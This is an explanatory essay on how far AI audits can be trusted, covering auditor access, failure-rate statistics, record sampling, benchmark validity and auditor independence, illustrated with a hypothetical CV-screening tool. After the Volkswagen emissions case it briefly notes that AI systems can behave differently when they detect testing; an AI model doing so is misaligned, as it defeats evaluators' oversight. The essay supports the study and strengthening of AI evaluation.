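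Secure enclaves address that problem with hardware. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) also produces a signed record of the result. Users can check this record to confirm that they are dealing with the model the auditor tested, but it does not show whether the test was a good one. Running benchmarks on the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on graphics chips, the usual hardware for large models.

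Cryptographic methods could reduce the auditor's share of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for checking a statistical claim, such as the share of outputs that meet some criterion. The developer runs the many evaluations needed to support the claim, and the auditor repeats far fewer to verify it. This would be most useful when each evaluation takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to judge the output.

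On-site review is already possible with existing technology. A developer that refuses all access to documents or internals for security reasons should be able to explain why supervised work on its own premises would not be safe enough.

### Refused access and silent reports

An auditor who asked for evidence and did not get it should report that. The IAASB's rules require a modified conclusion when the gap in the evidence is serious. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company, if it denies access without adequate justification. They would also let the company contest this before an independent arbiter, since some refusals are legitimate.

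*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks for the limits on the evaluator's access, any legal or strategic restrictions on publication, and whether the version tested differs from the version released. It also asks how the report deals with the "file drawer" problem, in which unwelcome results go unpublished.

METR's recent reports show how an auditor can be open about evidence its readers cannot see. Its account of the Hugging Face incident opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of a risk report by Anthropic, describes non-public material that METR received, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions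 that rest on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

Many reports do not describe what access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' own publications often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. A missing description does not show that the developer refused access, because the auditor may never have asked for it. But a reader should assume the auditor had only the access needed to produce the results in the report. For test scores alone, that means black-box queries, possibly to the public version and for a short time. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it means documents, interviews and some observation of staff at work.

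For the CV tool, a good access statement could be as short as this:

*We submitted 20,000 CVs to version 4.2 between 9 and 13 March. The vendor had agreed to open the test interface on 2 March, so we had five working days instead of ten and did not test CVs in languages other than English. We asked for the training data on 20 February. The vendor refused, citing applicants' privacy, and also declined to run our program on the data and send us the totals. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether the data were representative.*

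An employer could rely on the auditor's figures for English-language CVs. It would also know that nobody had tested the tool on applications in Polish, and that the vendor had turned down a way to answer the question about its data that would have protected applicants' privacy.

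## What a clean test result or sample rules out

An auditor with full access to the CV tool, its training data, and the vendor's files and staff may still find nothing wrong. How much that shows depends on the auditor's methods and how many cases they examined.

### Five audit methods

Most AI audits combine some of five methods. The table shows how an auditor using each one could miss the hidden penalty for CVs that mention a particular trade union.

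| Method | What the auditor does | How the auditor could miss the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads policies, test reports and logs | Nobody wrote the penalty down |
| Interviews | Asks staff how they build, test and release the tool | The staff do not know about the penalty, or do not mention it |
| Repeating the vendor's tests | Runs the same tests again and compares the results | No CV in the vendor's test file names the union |
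| Benchmark | Runs a standard set of test cases | The benchmark's designers did not think of unions |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to make the tool fail | The testers vary names, ages and schools, but not union membership |

The setting of a certification audit can limit what staff say in interviews. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, a guide appointed by the auditee normally accompanies each auditor. Certification bodies may also do some of the work remotely if they have analysed the risks first, but they must indicate this in the audit report.

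An auditor who repeats the vendor's tests and gets the same results has good evidence that the vendor reported them honestly. But the auditor has accepted the vendor's choice of test data and measures. An auditor who repeated the company's test of the repair-request tool would get an F1 score of 0.85 again, and would find the 30% recall for tenants writing in a second language only by splitting the results by group. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not just validate the ones the company selected.

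### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the auditor submits 300 CVs from well-qualified applicants, counts a failure whenever the tool misreads a CV and rejects the applicant, and finds no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that no failures appeared in 300 CVs.

Let p be the true failure rate. The tool handles any one CV correctly with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it handles all n correctly is

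(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

With 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the rate were above 1%, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The result doesn't show that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. If the tool handled a million such CVs, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 wrongly rejected applicants.

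| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

An auditor would need about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per result, a person would need 10,000 hours to judge them all.

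Small clean samples can still be useful when the failure is common. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the protective treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson also warn against inferring from limited data that a treatment is harmless.

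The same reasoning applies to AI safety benchmarks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a language model. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance. Even on the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 items, the model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 12% chance of giving no harmful answers. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but the calculations are easy to check. They support using existing benchmarks to test for common failures, but a developer needs other evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

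One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from about 1.0% to about 1.6%. But if the auditor can reproduce the failure, they have shown that the system can fail in that way, and no number of clean trials could disprove that.

The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events when it reports none. If the person or program scoring the CV test notices only half of the wrongful rejections, 300 apparently clean trials do not rule out a failure rate of 2%.

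### How many trials a test contains

The formula requires independent trials, and a test may contain far fewer of these than its reported number of cases. Test designers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each. If the tool handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra variant adds little information.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

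1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the auditor's 300 CVs came from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 3.4, so the 300 CVs would give only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The upper limit would rise from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation, but the limit would certainly rise.

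Many AI systems can also respond differently to the same input. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) submitted each prompt to a small language model 100 times. The safety failure rate was about 5.5% even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in twenty will usually pass if the auditor tries it only once. Running each prompt once can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe.

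Repeated sampling creates its own reporting problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced harmful responses, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, only one result gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate.

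In adversarial testing, the unit to count is the campaign rather than the individual attack. If an expert tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each one based on the last, the attacks aren't independent and together make up one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what the first person had learned.

One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. Safe systems would then survive it 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, so survival would multiply the odds that a system is safe by nine. If the same campaign also broke 85% of acceptably safe systems, survival would multiply those odds by only 1.5. A team's high success rate at breaking systems therefore doesn't show that its failure to break one is strong evidence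 of safety.

An auditor can check how well a test campaign finds faults by trying it on a system with a known fault. The CV vendor could add the union penalty to a copy of its tool and see whether the testers find it. If they miss it, their clean report on the real tool is no evidence that the tool is free of such a penalty.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

All these limits apply to the kind of input the auditor tested. They apply to real use only if the test cases resemble the inputs the system will receive there.

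If the tool misread none of the 20,000 English-language CVs in the earlier access statement, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.015%. But if 5% of an employer's applicants write in Polish and the tool fails on every Polish CV, it will fail on 5% of all applications, more than 300 times the limit. Testing another 20,000 English CVs would lower the limit without making this problem any easier to find.

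Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is not a flaw, since the designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, but it means that failure rates on these benchmarks cannot be used to estimate failure rates in everyday use. Kaur also could not check how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, because there is no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

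Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaved differently under test. The company installed software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official laboratory emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they measured emissions from cars driving on ordinary roads. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

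The laboratories had measured the emissions accurately, and repeating the test any number of times would have given the same clean result. AI systems can also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

### Samples of records

Similar arithmetic applies when the auditors of a management system sample a company's files. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 files on its model updates and complaints, and 2% of them, or 20 files, are faulty. An auditor picks 25 at random. Each has about a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one faulty file is

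1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

The other 60% of the time, none of the 25 files the auditor reads is faulty, so there is nothing to report. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file, the auditor would need to read almost 140.

The auditor who checked five of the CV vendor's forty updates had similar odds. If the vendor had skipped its tests on four updates, a random sample of five would have had a 43% chance of including at least one of those four.

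If the vendor ignored its procedure half the time, five random files would almost certainly include at least one violation. A small sample is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a procedure is in general use, but it can easily miss occasional lapses.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the files at random. If the vendor picks them, a clean sample shows little more than that the vendor has 25 good files. An auditor who picks risky cases, such as updates released just before a deadline, may find more faults but cannot use the result to estimate how many of the other files are faulty.

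### The square-root rule for sites

A company with many offices raises a similar problem, because auditors may not be able to visit them all. Under the main rule, known as MD 1, certification bodies may visit a sample of sites if the sites do very similar work, as bank branches do (IAF, 2023). For an initial audit of x sites, the minimum sample is √x, rounded up. For each year's surveillance audit it is 0.6√x. For recertification it is √x, or 0.8√x if the management system has proved effective.

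| Sites | Initial audit | Each surveillance audit | Recertification at the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,700 | 42 | 25 | 33 |

The auditors must also examine the central function, which controls the management system, at the initial audit, at recertification and at least once a year in between. A certification body must visit more sites when the work is risky or complex, or when there have been complaints.

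Under the rule, as a company grows, auditors visit a smaller share of its sites but become more likely to find a problem that affects a given percentage of them. If 5 of 100 sites have the problem, a random sample of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. If 85 of 1,700 sites do, which is also 5%, a random sample of 42 has a chance of nearly 90%. These figures assume a fully random sample, but only a quarter of it has to be random. The certification body picks the rest to be as varied as possible, taking account of complaints and past audit results, which may make finding a problem more likely.

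If auditors find a major nonconformity at any one site, the rule blocks the certificate for all sites, and the company may not drop that site from the scope to become certified.

Many AI companies cannot use the square-root rule, because their offices do different work. If the CV vendor trains its model in one city and handles complaints in another, the auditors have to visit both sites at the initial audit and at recertification. In each year between, they have to visit 30% of such sites. A company whose staff all work remotely in a shared online environment can count as a single virtual site. Some standards have their own rules on multiple sites, which take precedence over MD 1.

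MD 1 remains in force, although the IAF no longer maintains it. The IAF's successor took over that work along with the IAF's other activities, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). IAF's *GA Resolutions* list the documents the IAF withdrew when it closed, which do not include MD 1, and keep all others valid until further notice.

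### The impact ratio

Auditors of hiring tools often report an impact ratio instead of a count of failures. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It is the main measure in New York City's mandatory bias audits. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

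Suppose the CV tool shortlists 42 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which is above the line. But with so few applicants, luck could have moved the result a long way. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is to work with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is

√((1 − 0.42)/42 + (1 − 0.50)/50) ≈ 0.154

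The interval runs from 0.84 × e^(−1.96 × 0.154) to 0.84 × e^(1.96 × 0.154), which is about 0.62 to 1.14. The tool might therefore shortlist women at less than two-thirds of the rate for men, or at a higher rate than men. The auditor could truthfully write "no statistically significant difference between men and women", but a test this small would miss many serious differences.

| Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
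|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

With the same selection rates, the auditor would need nearly 4,000 applicants in each group before the whole interval was above 0.8. A small employer may never have that many, and the problem is worse for small ethnic groups. The auditor can add made-up or historical CVs to narrow the interval, but then has to show that these resemble the CVs of the employer's real applicants.

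### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A large and carefully run test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark labelled "fairness" has high construct validity if higher-scoring models really are fairer.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

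About 39% of the benchmarks were built at least partly from material chosen because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Another problem is contamination, where the test questions or very similar ones were in the model's training data. Models have done much worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of the originals.

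The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages could therefore be somewhat different today, but small errors would not change the finding that most of these papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark designers wrote. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other.

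Benchmarks of an ability such as reasoning mostly agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of other abilities. Safety benchmarks often disagreed. Some pairs of benchmarks for bias, or for refusal of harmful requests, ranked the models in almost unrelated or even opposite orders. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to judge the answers predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

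The results for BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, are especially relevant to a buyer because companies often report no other bias results when they release a commercial model. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.

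Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate qualities, and two good tests of different ones could easily disagree. A buyer still can't infer one kind of fairness from another. If the CV vendor advertises that the language model inside its tool scores 95% on BBQ, the employer learns something about how the model handles short puzzles about people, but very little about whether the tool ranks women's CVs fairly.

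## Who chose, paid and could dismiss the auditor

An auditor who finds a fault in the CV tool still has to decide whether to report it and how serious to say it is. If the vendor chose the auditor, pays the fee and can switch to another firm next year, the auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report. ISO/IEC 42001 certification normally works this way, as does much other private auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives other examples: financial accounts, food safety, timber and ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001.

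### Shopping, repeat business and consulting

A company can gain from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the CV vendor's management system has a serious weakness that a typical audit catches 70% of the time. If the vendor fails, it can apply to another certification body without fixing the weakness. The chance that at least one of three auditors misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The buyer sees only the certificate from the auditor who missed it.

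A vendor that knows which auditors are lenient can hire one without first failing stricter audits. Auditors then win business through a reputation for leniency, and they can charge less than their rivals by collecting less evidence.

The auditor also wants the client to come back. A three-year certificate brings the certification body an initial audit, surveillance audits and perhaps a recertification. Credit ratings, which bond issuers usually pay for themselves, offer some evidence that the prospect of repeat business matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

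Consulting makes the conflict worse, because an auditor with a large consulting contract has more to lose from a harsh report and may have to judge work that colleagues designed. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

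### What the impartiality rules forbid

The rules for certification bodies are strictest on consulting. Under the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB reproduces, a certification body may not offer management-system consultancy at all, or carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars it from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The CV vendor's certification body could not, for example, act as the vendor's external data protection officer.

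ISO/IEC 42006 also bans company-specific advice. An auditor may tell the vendor that its complaints process could be improved, but may not recommend a particular solution. Auditors may teach public courses on AI management systems if they use only generic, publicly available information, but this exemption does not cover in-house courses for a client. A certification body also cannot avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection" or an "assessment".

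Several other rules deal with relationships:

- A certification body should wait two years before certifying a management system on which it, or a consultancy related to it, has worked. The same gap applies to individual auditors who advised the client.
- It may not suggest that certification would be faster, easier or cheaper with a particular consultancy, and has to act if a consultancy makes such a claim about it.
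- It must refuse to certify where a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, as when its own wholly owned subsidiary asks it for a certificate.
- It must consult interested parties about threats to its impartiality, without letting one interest dominate.
- It needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, against claims that arise from its certification work.

The rules on fees are much weaker. The certification body has to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises income from clients as a potential threat, but sets no limit on the share of income that one client may provide or on how many years the relationship may last. The person who makes the certification decision took no part in the audit, which guards against an auditor who has grown too friendly with the client,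 but both work for a firm that wants the client to renew.

The vendor can also move a valid certificate to a different accredited body under another IAF rule, but the new body must first review the previous audit and any open nonconformities.

### Platforms that introduce the auditor

Some companies sell software that gathers a client's audit evidence and also introduce the client to an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one of them, the American start-up Delve, of fraud. According to *The Delve Scandal*, an article by Sherry, a reporter for the business magazine *Inc.*, the accuser alleged that Delve had produced identical audit reports for different clients, fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and used "certification mills" in India to approve the results. The article concerns security and privacy standards such as SOC 2 and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001.

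Delve disputed the allegations. It said that its templates were only starting points, that clients who adopt the same standard controls will naturally have similar reports, and that clients can bring their own auditor or pick one from its network of independent, accredited firms. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Neither outlet reported a finding by a court or regulator. Two clients announced new reviews of their controls, and one of them, Wispr Flow, said it had found gaps between its policies and practice.

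Whether or not the allegations are true, Delve's description of its own service raises a question about independence. An auditor in such a network depends on the platform for future clients, so it has a second reason to avoid awkward findings. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists commissions for client referrals as a possible threat to impartiality. The buyer of the CV tool should therefore ask who paid the auditor and who introduced it to the vendor.

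### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the state regulator.

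The rules of this system included strong safeguards. Each four-person team needed scientific qualifications, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

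Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system at a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
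4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
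| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The old reports also showed signs of invented readings. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, where the auditors had reported 7% over it.

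Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the difference. The firms evidently could measure pollution but had little reason to report it accurately under the old system.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of plants just inside the dust limit, while the re-checks found 14% there.

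About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new system had cut theirs by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

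The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Two findings suggest that accuracy-based pay and re-checks both mattered. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay began to depend on accuracy, and under the old system, firms reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been re-checked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

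### From factories to AI

Qualifications, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing their licence did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. This is a reason to doubt that certifying AI auditors' skills will be enough. Gujarat's 29% rate of false findings can't be assumed for AI audits, because nobody seems to have re-checked a random sample of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

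Re-checks would work better for tests of the CV tool than for judgements about how the vendor manages risk. A second team can repeat a test much as it would repeat a pollution reading, but two honest auditors may disagree about how well a vendor manages risk. If auditors' pay depended on agreement, they might write what they expected the re-checker to write.

The plants also had more to fear from a bad report than AI vendors in voluntary schemes do. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. An AI vendor that fails its audit loses only its certificate, and it can leave the scheme if the auditors become too strict. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed, and others disputed that the rules applied to them.

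### Remedies compared

Most proposals for making auditors more independent change one or two parts of the relationship:

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditee no longer pays the auditor directly | The auditee can still shop around if it chooses the auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | The auditee cannot choose or dismiss the auditor | The regulator may assign someone who does not understand the system |
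| Random re-checks | A false report carries a risk | A second auditor cannot always repeat the finding |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for long | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client |
| Cooling-off period | Auditors do not judge their own recent advice | The auditor still wants to keep the client |
| Overseer of auditors | Someone can bar or fine bad auditors | The overseer may not find out which reports are false |

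Governments differ on whether companies must rotate their auditors. EU law generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. In the United States, Congress left compulsory rotation out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it. Each new auditor also has to learn how the client works, which for a complicated AI system could use up much of the time available for testing.

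The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress gave it power to decide who may audit listed companies, to investigate audit firms and to fine them. Congress also funded the board through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so the audit firms it inspected could not cut off its income. Listed companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

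Accreditation bodies have a similar role in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but auditors know when an accreditation assessor is watching. Unannounced re-checks would be a stronger deterrent. If a certification body does ten audits poorly, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, the chance that none is re-checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Assigning auditors is the most direct way to keep companies from shopping for one, and EU law already provides for something similar in a few cases. Under the AI Act, a company that needs a notified body to assess its biometric system can normally choose which one. But if the system is meant for police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority does the assessment.

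A buyer can get part of the benefit without a regulator. The employer could itself choose and pay a tester for the CV tool, or share the cost with other employers. The vendor would then control only the tester's access to the tool. Donations can also replace fees, as they largely do for the evaluator METR.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

The new system in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice the going rate, not counting the cost of the re-checks. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy to fund the pool. AI companies might reasonably object to paying for an auditor they had not chosen, especially if that auditor also worked for a competitor and would see confidential material.

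Assigning auditors also requires enough competent ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it could use. In September 2025, only seven certification bodies were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The audit team also has to understand the AI systems in scope, so a random draw for the CV vendor might have just two or three eligible firms.

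In the same month, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the British market "nascent" and wrote that third-party assurance firms faced "numerous barriers to success". It projected that the whole market could grow more than eighteenfold by 2035, to over £18.8 billion, if the country removed barriers to wider AI adoption. The projection comes from a government that wants to promote the industry, and it does not measure the quality of the audits.

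A larger market for AI audits would ease a shortage of auditors. But if vendors keep choosing their own auditors and no one checks the results, it could also make lenient auditors easier to find. In Gujarat, environmental auditors competed so hard on price that the average fee fell below the cost of the measurements an audit required.

### When the auditor is an AI system

AI systems can do some of the work of scarce human auditors, such as reading every complaint file instead of a sample. But an AI auditor may have the same blind spots as the system it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore propose to grade an audit's independence on three scales:

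| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The audited AI system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The company that runs the system or keeps its logs |
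| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that fabricates a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A firm that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data, for the checks that matter most | Someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed the auditor of the CV tool, but the auditor used the vendor's own model to read the tool's account of its own behaviour, the audit would get a 0. If a client will not disclose which model it uses, its auditor can get no more than 1 on the second scale. A named person must always issue the opinion.

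The second scale rests on a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault. Let p_A be the chance that the vendor's own checks miss it, p_B the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that the misses are unrelated. If both reviewers miss equally often, a ρ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

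p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose the vendor and the auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults, so the auditor catches 80% of the faults that the vendor missed. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, both miss the same 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, and the auditor catches only 40% of the faults that the vendor missed, even though it still misses 20% of faults overall.

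Adding more AI auditors of the same kind helps little. The design effect reduces the effective size of a panel of similar auditors, just as it does for a test made up of similar CVs. If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, a panel of any size provides no more information than two independent auditors. Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

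For this reason, the top grade requires fixed-rule software for the most important checks. A short program that counts how many men and women the CV tool shortlists cannot inherit a language model's prejudices, but it measures only what it was programmed to count.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well whole audits would work, using an AI agent that checks invoices as their example. In their calculation, an internal team that uses the same model family and ordinary logs finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-evident records finds and reports 77% to 90%, depending on the type of fault. These figures come from assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and not from measurements of real audits.

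At least one of the values looks generous. The calculations imply that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds. Under Gujarat's old system, re-checks found 44% of readings over the legal limit, while the auditors reported about 15% over it, or roughly one violation in three. Under the new system, the auditors reported nearly nine in ten violations. The comparison is loose because some auditors under the old system may never have taken the readings, but it suggests that who pays could matter much more than it does in the model.

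### Evidence that the auditee could have altered

False records can mislead even an independent auditor. The logs of the CV tool's decisions are normally stored on servers that the vendor or its hosting company controls, and either could edit them before the auditor arrives. The vendor can make later changes detectable by signing each record and regularly giving an outsider a digital fingerprint of the whole log. But the vendor could still write a false record to begin with, unless secure hardware runs the tool and produces the records itself.

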